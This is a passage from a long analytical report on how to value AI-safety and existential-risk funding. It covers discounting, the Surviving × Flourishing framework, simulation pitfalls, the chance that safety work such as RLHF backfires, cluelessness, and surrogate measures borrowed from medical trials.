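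Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, adds a more general reason for doubt. Most of today's worst existential risks come from technologies that didn't exist a hundred years ago, so people then could hardly have imagined them. Even if people learn to control AI and engineered pathogens, they may invent something worse. He still finds a time of perils plausible, and thinks any such period will probably be mostly over in a thousand years if humanity lasts that long.

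*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions whether the case for reducing risk depends on risk falling over time. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Suppose an analyst considers 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at the first rate and 10,000 at the second, so the analyst should expect it to last 5,500 years. That corresponds to a risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

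This helps someone who thinks the risk is low now and will stay low. Someone who puts AI risk at 10% this century and the risk in later centuries at 1% is already assuming a time of perils, and needs an argument for it.

The same averaging applies to a fall in risk. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance to the last row of the table and a 90% chance to permanent danger. Surviving this century is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 6, or about 105 centuries, and a microdoom is worth about a million lives. Nearly all of that value comes from the 10% chance. The analyst would have to lower that chance to about 0.6% for permanent danger to account for half the total. Thorstad's objections to the arguments for a fall may well justify 10% instead of 50%, which would divide the value by about five, but it is harder to see how they could justify 0.6%.

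A million lives per microdoom is still not a reliable figure. The 0.1% in the table has no more evidence behind it than the 10%, and the result is proportional to one and inversely proportional to the other. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also argues that three common errors inflate such estimates, and that correcting them might undermine the moral case for giving the work overwhelming priority.

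### Effects that later events cancel

Events other than extinction could also cancel the effect of a grant. Tarsney considers a project that makes it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation will exist a thousand years from now. If a catastrophe later destroys that civilisation, the project makes no difference from then on. The same is true if, without the project, humanity would have died out but another intelligent species, from Earth or elsewhere, would have replaced it. He calls both kinds of event exogenous nullifying events, where "exogenous" means the project doesn't affect how often they happen.

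If these events occur at a constant average rate, the difference the project makes lasts for one divided by that rate. At one event every 10,000 years, it lasts 10,000 years on average. For a population that stays on Earth and doesn't grow, this gives:

*value = change in the probability of survival × value per year ÷ nullifying events per year*

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health, where he assumes it would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately picks a very low figure for the effect on survival. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

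On his assumptions, humanity produces about 6 billion years of healthy life each year. Multiplying by the change in probability gives 0.00012 healthy years for every year that the difference lasts. To match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, the difference would have to last 83 million years. Nullifying events would then need to occur at a rate below 0.000000012 a year, which would be hard for a civilisation on one planet to achieve.

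Space settlement makes the requirement much easier to meet. In Tarsney's other model, people begin to spread to other stars in about a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so the value of each year keeps rising. In this model, reducing existential risk beats public health if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years (0.000135 a year). If they happen once every 100,000 years, reducing existential risk is about 33,000 times as good.

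With these thresholds, the result depends on whether risk will fall. A one-in-six risk per century is about 0.18% a year, which is 13 times too high for the project to win even if people settle the stars. If the risk is 0.1% per century, an average of one event every 100,000 years, the project wins by the factor of 33,000.

These results depend on Tarsney's assumption that a million dollars reduces risk very little. The fellowship at the start of this report removed 4 microdooms for $2 million, or 2 per million dollars, which is 100 million times his figure. At that rate, the project beats public health by more than 100 to 1, even if humanity never leaves Earth, faces a one-in-six risk in every century, and the analyst counts only people who live more than a thousand years from now. A funder who accepts the fellowship's rate can therefore settle this comparison without Tarsney's model, which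 is most useful to someone who suspects that the true rate is many orders of magnitude lower.

Small probabilities can still produce a large expected value. Tarsney assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events occur less than once in a million years. Even with unfavourable assumptions about everything else, the project has 47 times the expected value of public health. Almost all of that value depends on both possibilities being true, which has a one-in-a-million chance, and on the money affecting survival at all, which is also very unlikely. Tarsney is uneasy about this and accepts that someone who rejects bets of this kind may reasonably reject the conclusion.

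The rate of nullifying events can also differ between projects. Tarsney suspects that reforms to institutions and changes in social values are easier to reverse than extinction, and more likely to happen later anyway if they fail now. By his reasoning, a better constitution might have a large effect for 200 years and none after that. This is a problem for any project that aims to improve the future rather than only prevent extinction.

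### Surviving and Flourishing

Microdooms leave out improvements of that kind. MacAskill covers both survival and improvement with a product of two factors:

*value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing*

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill illustrates these with 0.8 for Surviving and 0.1 for Flourishing, which he says are close to his own views. Multiplying the two gives an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future.

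If Surviving starts at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, raising Surviving by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising Flourishing by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8%, which is eight times as much. Removing every risk to survival would add 2%, while making Flourishing perfect would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Increasing Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

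| Surviving | Flourishing | Points of Surviving worth one point of Flourishing | Gain from perfect Flourishing ÷ gain from perfect Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

The first row shows what happens if most futures in which humanity survives are nearly as good as possible. That could be true if many kinds of society are close to the best, or if people tend to discover what is valuable and act on it. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue against both. They think only a narrow range of possible futures is close to the best, and that a world that seemed wonderful by present standards might still fall far short. A funder who disagrees with them has no reason to prefer work on Flourishing.

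The eight-to-one ratio compares percentage points, and a point may be much harder to gain on one scale than on the other. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 11% makes the future a tenth better, while raising Surviving from 80% to 81% makes it an eightieth better. If a project could raise either factor by the same proportion, the two improvements would be worth the same, because the formula multiplies the factors.

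MacAskill accepts that work on Flourishing is probably less tractable, meaning that the same effort achieves less. He calls this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority. For work on Flourishing, he suggests preventing small groups from seizing power with AI, giving AI systems good values that they can reflect on, and deciding well who controls space and what rights digital beings should have. He also thinks that fewer people work on these problems than on preventing catastrophe, because almost everyone already wants to avoid dying in one.

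Little is known about tractability. The fellowship removes 2 microdooms per million dollars, which raises Surviving by 0.0002 percentage points. If a point of Flourishing is worth eight points of Surviving, a project on Flourishing would match the fellowship by raising Flourishing by 0.000025 points for the same money. The small size of that number is not evidence that the increase would be easy to achieve. For Surviving, an analyst can start from the size of the field and a guess about what the whole field has achieved, but nobody has made a comparable guess for work on Flourishing. Tarsney's worry about reversible changes also applies, although a decision enforced by powerful AI systems might last much longer than past reforms have.

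The formula's two factors are connected in a way the formula doesn't show. A project that prevents a catastrophe makes a difference only in a world that was heading for one. Such a world is more likely than average to have reckless companies and governments that can't cooperate, so MacAskill expects its future to be worse than average even if the catastrophe is prevented. If Flourishing is 5% in worlds heading for catastrophe and 10% overall, a point of Surviving gained by preventing catastrophes adds only 0.05% of the value of the best feasible future. A point of Flourishing is then worth 16 points of Surviving instead of 8. MacAskill sees little reason to expect the reverse, that projects to improve Flourishing mostly succeed in worlds unlikely to survive.

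A world that barely survives AI may also stay dangerous for longer. The time-of-perils figure of 10 million lives per microdoom assumes a risk of only 0.1% in every later century, which may be too low for such a world. If its later risk were 1% per century, each microdoom removed would save a million lives.

Since Surviving covers only this century, the risk of later catastrophes lowers Flourishing. Suppose humanity survives this century and then faces a one-in-six risk in each later century. It can expect about five more centuries, a tiny share of the millions of years it could have had. Flourishing would be close to zero however pleasant those five centuries were. Anyone who accepts Thorstad's constant risk should therefore set Flourishing far below 0.1, and should count work that makes later centuries safer as work on Flourishing. Used this way, MacAskill's formula and the time-of-perils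 model represent the same disagreement about what happens after this century.

### When the risk reduction happens

The value of survival may also depend on when powerful AI arrives. A rough research note estimates this value for three dates when AI systems might fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It considers only futures without an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems don't permanently take control from people. For each date, its two authors separately estimated the chance of avoiding each of four other failures, then multiplied those chances. They assumed that any one of these failures would prevent a near-best future.

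The table gives one author's estimates in full, each conditional on avoiding the failures above it, and both authors' totals.

| Chance of avoiding the failure | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with bad values in charge | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Poor reflection, or failure to combine different values | 50% | 55% | 40% |
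| Value of the future without takeover, this author | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value of the future without takeover, other author | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(The first author's percentages for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.)

By this author's figures, the same cut in takeover risk is worth about 29% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than if it does in 2027 (0.27 / 0.21 ≈ 1.29). By the other author's figures, it is worth about 54% more. If AI arrives very early, both expect institutions to have less time to respond and a small group to be more likely to use AI to seize power. If it arrives late, they expect China to have more influence, which they think makes extreme concentration of power more likely. One reader objected that they had hardly explained why the United States would lose its lead.

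The authors call these numbers rough, and in places "illegible guesses". Their two sets of estimates differ by a factor of four to five on how good a future without takeover would be in 2027 or 2035, but much less on the ratio between the dates. The ratio is enough for a funder choosing which date to prepare for, but a funder choosing between preventing takeover and improving the future needs the estimates of quality themselves. With an 80% chance of avoiding takeover and a 2035 date, raising the future's quality by one percentage point is worth as much as reducing takeover risk by 3 points on one author's figures and 12 on the other's.

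A difference of 29% or 54% is also small compared with how much a project's effect on risk can vary with the date AI arrives. Someone who can lower takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035, but by two if it arrives in 2027, should still prepare for 2027 if both dates are equally likely. The authors find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers are in this position, because they can start at once and the field will be smaller in 2027. They advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, because new organisations and training programmes take years to absorb money. A fellowship that recruits beginners in late 2026 can do almost nothing about AI that arrives in 2027, so nearly all of its value comes from the later dates.

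## Handling uncertainty and possible harm

Most of the calculations so far use a single number for each input, such as 0.2 microdooms for a research year. An analyst who thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 can instead enter that range and specify which parts are more likely. A computer then draws a random value for each input, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces many possible answers instead of one.

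In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere recommends choosing a distribution by finding very rough lower and upper bounds and fitting a standard curve between them. For quantities with no natural upper limit, he often uses a lognormal distribution, which treats an estimate as equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. For probabilities, he uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

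### One model, three prices

Sempere's model of the AI safety field divides the field's cost by the risk it has removed. The model shows how much depends on the way an analyst summarises the list.

| Summary of the simulated results | Price of one basis point |
|---|---|
| Mean cost per basis point | $94 billion |
| Median cost per basis point | $27 million |
| Mean basis points per million dollars (0.136), turned upside down | $7.4 million |

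All three come from the same inputs. The mean cost is so high because some of the simulated fields removed almost no risk, and dividing by such a small reduction gives an extremely high cost.

For example, suppose a $10 million project has an equal chance of removing 10 basis points of risk or only 0.001. The cost per basis point is $1 million in the first case and $10 billion in the second, so the average is about $5 billion. But a funder who backs many projects like this removes about 5 basis points per project on average, at a cost of about $2 million per basis point.

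A funder with a fixed budget who wants to remove as much risk as possible in expectation should use the mean risk removed per dollar, which works out to $7.4 million per basis point in Sempere's model. The median shows whether the work is more likely than not to beat a given price. If the funding bar is $10 million per basis point, safety research passes on the first measure and fails on the second, because it will probably turn out worse than the bar but the good cases are good enough to make up for it. The mean cost per basis point would matter only to someone who had promised to keep paying until exactly one basis point was gone, whatever the price.

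The $94 billion figure is unstable. The standard deviation of the simulated costs is about $70 trillion, so even with a million draws the mean would have a standard error of $70 billion, and rerunning the simulation could give a very different answer. The $7.4 million figure is more stable, but it depends on the optimistic end of the inputs, especially the guess that the field may have removed as much as two percentage points of risk.

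### Inputs that move together

Simulations usually draw each input separately, as if knowing one told the analyst nothing about the others. Errors then partly cancel, because it is unlikely that every input is at its worst at once. If Sempere's four inputs are independent and lognormal, the ratios between the top and bottom of their ranges combine like this:

*ln(total factor) = √[(ln 200)² + (ln 33)² + (ln 2.1)² + (ln 2.3)²]*

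The total comes to a factor of about 630, close to the nearly 700 in his results.

The inputs probably aren't independent, though. A field of 10,000 people has most likely removed more risk than a field of 300. If field size and risk removed were perfectly correlated, most of the uncertainty about each would cancel in the division, and the total factor would drop to about 8. If instead all four inputs erred in whichever direction made the price worse, the factor would be about 33,000, even with the same input ranges. Nobody knows how strong any link between field size and risk removed is, so an analyst should at least run the model with and without one.

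Correlation between a project's chance of backfiring and the value of the future can also change the sign of the result. Suppose a project is 70% likely to help and 30% likely to do equal harm, and humanity's future is equally likely to be worth 1,000 units or 1. If the project's effect is independent of the future's value, its expected value is 0.4 × 500.5, or about 200 units for each catastrophe it could prevent or cause. If the harmful cases all fall in the worlds with the long future, the expected value is about −100. Rethink Priorities similarly warns about its own model that work on existential risk might turn out to be massively negative in expectation if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where people would have settled space quickly.

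### Putting harm into the model

The student's calculator from 2026 had no input for harm. A reader objected that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested a fix, which was to give safety work a 90% chance of cutting AI risk by 10% for each doubling of the field and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%:

*0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%*

Adding the possibility of harm lowers the benefit by only a fifth, because the harm is unlikely and no larger than the benefit. If the harm were five times as large, the net reduction would be 4%, and at nine times it would be zero. If the harm and benefit were the same size but the chance of helping were 55%, the net reduction would be 1%, and a slightly lower estimate of that chance would eliminate it.

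The same arithmetic gives the value of learning whether the work would help or do harm before funding it. A funder who could learn this, and would drop harmful work, would get 9% instead of 8% in the first case and 5.5% instead of 1% in the 55% case. The reader was not much interested in the extra inputs. He thought that anyone starting a career in AI safety should first be able to explain how safety work had done harm in the past and how they would avoid repeating it.

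Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model, which compares work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare, allows for the possibility of harm. According to a user who listed the default settings, a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, so the overall chances are 2.5% for benefit and 1.1% for harm. For a larger project in the same model, a user reports that the harm is 30% as large as the benefit. If the small project works the same way, the possibility of harm reduces its expected benefit by 13%. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the reduction would be 43%.

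These defaults are placeholders. In the discussion under Shiller's *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, one of the developers says users should take them all lightly. A commenter had noticed that a "megaproject" costing billions of dollars was more likely to have no effect than the small project, and the developer agreed that this looked wrong. Anyone using the megaproject as a benchmark should also check its cost per basis point. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* describes it as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts that to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

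In each simulation, the model randomly selects whether the project works, fails or backfires, rather than discounting every result for the chance of failure. This shows users how often the money would be wasted, but it makes the average very noisy. If a project averts 10 microdooms, it prevents extinction about 1.5 times in 150,000 simulations, the number the model originally ran, so one extra lucky or unlucky draw can change the average substantially. Rethink Priorities found that when users allowed for a long future, the average swung between positive and negative from run to run and stabilized only with billions of simulations. A commenter asked why the team hadn't calculated the average directly. Shiller and his colleagues had wanted a method that would still work as the model grew more complicated.

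An average also doesn't show the chance of failure, which matters to some funders. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* considers people who dislike spending money that makes no difference or does harm. Someone who cares only about expected value would choose a gamble on saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain if the gamble's chance of success were above 1%. On one of the study's models, someone who required at least a 3% chance to take that gamble would fund none of the existential-risk projects considered. In an informal poll, about a third of the risk-averse respondents required more than 5%. Even slight aversion of this kind made the riskier existential-risk project worse than doing nothing.

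An aversion to the worst outcomes is different, because extinction is among the worst and a project that makes it less likely gains value. There is also a reason for funders to resist the first kind. One project with a 3.6% chance of an effect will probably achieve nothing, but among 100 independent projects there is a 97% chance that at least one does something. If every funder refuses such projects, nobody gets the few that work. (The argument fails if all 100 would do harm for the same reason.)

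Rethink Priorities uses the later version of the model to divide donations among charitable funds, and last applied it in May 2026. This version no longer relies on one average but scores each fund's effects over six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and under eight attitudes to risk. Some of these attitudes discount optimistic scenarios, and others give significant extra weight to avoiding harm. Rethink Priorities then combines 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights and approach to risk, and the share given to each worldview is a judgement. Effects beyond 500 years can dominate a fund's score even when given a small weight, so it matters that some of the worldviews give them no weight.

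### Did RLHF research do more harm than good?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that may have backfired. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop RLHF to teach AI systems goals that nobody knows how to write down. RLHF also makes chatbots much more pleasant to use.

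Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, stands by his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He had long thought that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what it does, and RLHF is a basic version of that. He doesn't think progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He answers the charge that RLHF sped up AI by arguing that it made little commercial difference at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well and cruder fixes deal with many of the obvious problems.

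One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was baffled by this because it came just after the success of ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 almost only in its use of RLHF. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra research investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF was responsible for most of this effect.

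The other main defence is that somebody would have done it anyway. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 and would obviously have tried this or something equally good.

The RLHF research was worth doing only if it removed more risk than it added by bringing dangerous AI forward. To illustrate the added risk with invented numbers, suppose that ChatGPT brought dangerous AI forward by ten weeks, that half of this was due to RLHF, and that there was a 20% chance nobody else would have developed RLHF in time. Safety researchers are then responsible for one week. On the earlier estimates, a year of the whole field's work removes 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of risk, so losing a week adds 20 to 60 microdooms. If a year of delay removes two percentage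 points of risk, losing a week adds nearly 400.

The 20% applies to the benefit as well. If Schulman's team would have produced RLHF within months, safety researchers also deserve little credit for whatever RLHF has done to make models safer. Defenders need to identify a benefit that came specifically from safety researchers developing RLHF early, such as a head start on harder methods of supervision. The same participant conceded that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well on GPT-3, which suggests that the head start was worth less than its supporters had hoped. Neither side had measured the weeks gained or the improvement in safety. A forecaster in 2017 would have had even less evidence, but could at least have included commercial use in the estimate.

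### Shrinking high estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take expected-value estimates literally, even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning they are too high as often as they are too low. Extraordinarily good projects are rare, while large errors in rough estimates are common. If a rough estimate puts a project at a thousand times the value of a typical one, the most likely explanation is that the project is decent and the estimate is far too high.

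The remedy is to start with a prior, which is a view of how good projects of this kind usually are, and to let the estimate move it only as far as the estimate's precision justifies. It is easiest to work in powers of ten above the prior median:

*adjusted estimate = raw estimate × prior spread² ÷ (prior spread² + error²)*

The spread and the error are standard deviations, also in powers of ten. An estimate of 1,000 times the prior median is 3 powers of ten above it. If the prior spread is 1 and the error is 2, the adjusted estimate is 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.6 powers of ten, which is about 4 times the prior median.

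The table shows what happens to the same 1,000-fold estimate under other assumptions.

| Error in the estimate | Prior spread 0.5 | Prior spread 1 | Prior spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | 250 times | 670 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 32 times | 250 times |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 4 times | 32 times |

Shrinking the estimates can reverse a ranking. If a well-measured project is estimated at 10 times the prior median, with an error of only 0.3, its estimate shrinks to about 8 times the median, which ranks it above the speculative project at 4 times.

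The 4 and the 8 are medians, which raises the same problem that produced three prices from Sempere's model. When possible values are spread over powers of ten, a wide range pulls the mean far above the median, and the speculative project still has a wide range after the adjustment. Its mean is about 33 times the prior median, compared with about 10 times for the well-measured project, so a funder who maximises expected value would still choose the speculative one. However, the average project in this prior is worth 14 times the median, so the speculative project is only about 2.3 times as good as average. The correction makes a modest difference to such a funder, but a large one to somebody who wants the project that will probably do more good.

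Michael Dickens applied the method in 2016 in a spreadsheet for choosing where to donate. He gave each input an 80% range, used lognormal distributions for both the prior and the estimates, and measured everything against the direct benefit of giving cash to poor families. His raw estimate for AI safety research was about a hundred times as high as his estimate for animal advocacy. It was also much less certain, and after the adjustment animal advocacy ranked higher, at 20,000 times the value of giving cash, compared with 10,000 times for AI safety.

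Those results depended heavily on the priors. Dickens had set the prior median at 10 times the value of cash for animal advocacy and 100 times for work on the far future. When he set both to 1, the results fell to 240 and 119. The estimate for AI safety fell by a factor of more than 80 without any new evidence, though the order stayed the same. He also noted that a Pareto prior, under which extreme successes are more common, would discount uncertain, high-value work far less.

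The prior is also a guess, as critics rightly point out. The usual reply is that nobody can avoid having one. Taking the raw estimate at face value means assuming an extremely wide prior, under which a project a million times better than normal would not be very surprising. In global health, an analyst can look at how charities with good evidence have turned out. Nobody has seen how much existential risk any past AI safety project removed, so the prior has to come from judgement about how often ambitious research or lobbying succeeds. A funder can try several priors and see whether the decision changes.

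Shrinkage can also count the same doubt twice. An analyst who has already entered low probabilities for every step because such projects usually fail shouldn't then shrink the result for the same reason. Shrinkage doesn't fix plain mistakes either. Dickens ranked spreading good values among AI researchers as his best option, at 100,000 times the value of cash, until he found an arithmetic error that had inflated the raw estimate by several powers of ten.

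### When no net figure may exist

Everything above assumes that the analyst can assign a probability to each possibility. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* observes that two experts in this field may answer 15% and 80% when asked for the same probability, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain. Averaging the two answers gives 47.5%, but it's hard to justify believing that figure.

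Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, asks whether anyone can know that lives millions of years from now will be good on balance. He points to the poor record of long-range forecasts, including Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions declines towards chance after about five years. If people know nothing about whether the future will be good or bad on balance, the good and bad possibilities cancel and survival has no expected long-run value. Kruus finds that existential-risk work is then less cost-effective than some global health charities.

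That finding also depends on the price of reducing risk, because people alive now still count. One microdoom saves 8,000 of them, so nets at $5,000 a life save more people per dollar only if a microdoom costs more than $40 million. In Sempere's model, a microdoom costs about $74,000 going by the mean risk removed per dollar, the measure that suits a funder with a fixed budget. Going by the mean cost, it would be $940 million, and nets would do better. Even a little knowledge about whether the future will be good also matters a lot if the future is large. With a 55% chance that the future is good and a 45% chance that it is equally bad, the 10 million lives per microdoom in the most favourable time-of-perils case become 1 million. Kruus accepts that the result is sensitive to the size of the future population if people are only partly ignorant. People who can't forecast the details of a distant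 society can still have some idea whether life in it is worth living, since its members will be trying to make it so.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves draws a distinction between simple and complex cluelessness that bears more directly on grants. In simple cluelessness, the unknown effects give no reason to lean either way. Delaying a stranger for a minute might change who is born and lead to a saint or a tyrant, but both are equally likely, so the effects cancel. Greaves doesn't find this troubling. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. The testing bill might catch dangerous models, or it might slow careful companies and let careless ones lead. Not knowing which effect is stronger doesn't make them cancel.

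Anthony DiGiovanni extended this in 2025 to the problem of unawareness: analysts cannot list every possible consequence of a grant, and they understand many of those they do list only vaguely. He argues that a single precise probability would then be arbitrary, that a range represents such beliefs better, and that the range may be too wide to tell whether an action is good or bad overall.

Suppose that the testing campaign removes 18 microdooms if the law helps and adds 18 if it backfires, and that any probability of helping from 40% to 80% seems defensible. The net effect then ranges from 3.6 microdooms added to 10.8 removed, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the campaign is better than doing nothing. Removing one more microdoom would only shift the range to between 2.6 added and 11.8 removed, which still wouldn't settle it. This differs from the campaign being exactly as good as doing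 nothing, because in that case any small improvement would make it better.

The most common reply is that funders have to do something, and keeping the money has unknown consequences too. A funder who settles on 60% gets an estimate of 3.6 microdooms removed, has a reason to act, and can be consistent from one grant to the next. DiGiovanni's side can accept that people must choose but deny that this is evidence for 60% over 50%; on their view, the funder would be deciding on some other ground.

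Another reply is to accept ranges but deny that they always straddle zero. If the probability that the law helps lies between 60% and 80%, the campaign removes between 3.6 and 10.8 microdooms, so it is beneficial on every defensible view. This is a reason to prefer projects with few routes to harm. However, the range covers only effects that somebody has thought of, and a project's supporters tend to think of more ways for it to succeed than to do harm. This bias is a reason to doubt that the effects nobody has imagined cancel out, as they do in the case of the delayed stranger.

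Some people would set aside the effects they can't weigh and base their decision on the rest. This helps much more with malaria nets, where they can still weigh the lives of the children saved, than with AI safety, where it's often unclear whether a law or research project makes even the next ten years safer.

Others argue that ordinary judgement must have some value, because people have reduced disease and prevented accidents without ever listing all the consequences. Sceptics reply that those successes show skill at reaching goals that people could observe within years, and that nobody has checked whether those successes made the very long run better.

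## Testing whether an intermediate goal tracks the final outcome

Every conversion so far assumes that progress on some intermediate goal means less risk. Medical researchers have long relied on similar assumptions. A trial may need many years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers often judge the drug by a surrogate, such as tumour size, even though the surrogate sometimes improves while more patients die.

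### Extra heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system and leave the patient with extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that kills within minutes if untreated. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths among heart-attack survivors in the late 1980s. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how the trial randomly assigned patients to one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo. It randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so the treatment was achieving the intermediate goal. Over an average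 of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the matching placebos, a difference of nearly five deaths per 100 patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts.

Suppressing the extra heartbeats may still have helped a little. If it prevented one death per 100 patients, the drugs must have caused nearly six in other ways, and counting the heartbeats would have shown only the benefit.

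### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate needs in order to stand in for the true outcome. If a trial finds no effect on the surrogate, that should be valid evidence of no effect on the outcome, as *Informed decision‐making* puts his definition. The main requirement is:

*P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)*

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, learning whether the patient took the drug shouldn't change the prognosis. This requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

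Research years would have to meet the same standard to be a perfect surrogate for the effect of a fellowship. For any given number of research years, existential risk would have to be the same whether or not the fellowship had produced them. This condition fails if some fellows later use their training to make AI more capable, or if their research is less useful than other people's. (The weights in a QARY are meant to fix the second problem.) It also fails if former fellows make their employers more cautious, in which case research years understate the benefit.

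A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome doesn't show that changing one will change the other. Extra heartbeats can predict death because a badly damaged heart causes both, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's criteria don't account for common causes, so a surrogate can satisfy them even if the treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't cause its effect on the outcome. Similarly, cautious managers might be the reason some AI companies both publish a lot of safety research and have fewer accidents. Paying a reckless company to publish the same research wouldn't make its managers cautious.

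### Combining several early measures

A treatment usually affects the outcome by more than one route, so a single early measure is likely to miss something. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use one dataset to learn how the early measures predict the late outcome, and an experiment to learn how the treatment changes the early measures. In the simplest version, the estimated long-run effect is a weighted sum:

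*long-run effect = Σ (effect on each early measure × that measure's weight in predicting the late outcome)*

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older data, the chance of finishing school is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.3 higher for each extra point in reading. The index then predicts that smaller classes raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

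The method rests on three assumptions. The experiment must be a fair comparison, for example because the treatment was assigned at random. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition. They must also predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate how the method can fail. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were probably more likely to buy. A clickbait advert raises clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overestimate its effect on sales. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error.

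Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, which assigned people to the programme at random, it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set Riverside's long-run results aside and tried to predict them using weights from three other places. With six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded.

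With only one quarter's data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues needed the full nine years of results to know that six quarters were enough and one wasn't. They suggest building a library of indices that have worked in several studies of the same kind of programme, so that evaluators of the next job-training scheme don't have to wait nine years.

### How well the index works

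Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test on nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the trials followed people for between 5 and 20 years. For each trial, they calculated the long-run effect, then hid the late outcomes and tried to recover the effect from earlier surveys. They trained the index on the control group and tried five prediction methods, from a regression on a single measure to machine learning.

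Across 743 comparisons, the average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations. On average, every method underestimated it by 0.05 to 0.07, so the index captured about half of the true effect or less. Even for the best methods, the typical error, counting overestimates too, was 0.10, about as large as the average effect.

The index also looked more precise than it was. Its standard errors were on average about half the size of those from the actual trials, because the index ignores random variation in the late outcome. Standard errors also don't include the index's bias, so a reader who looked only at them would trust the index more than the trials.

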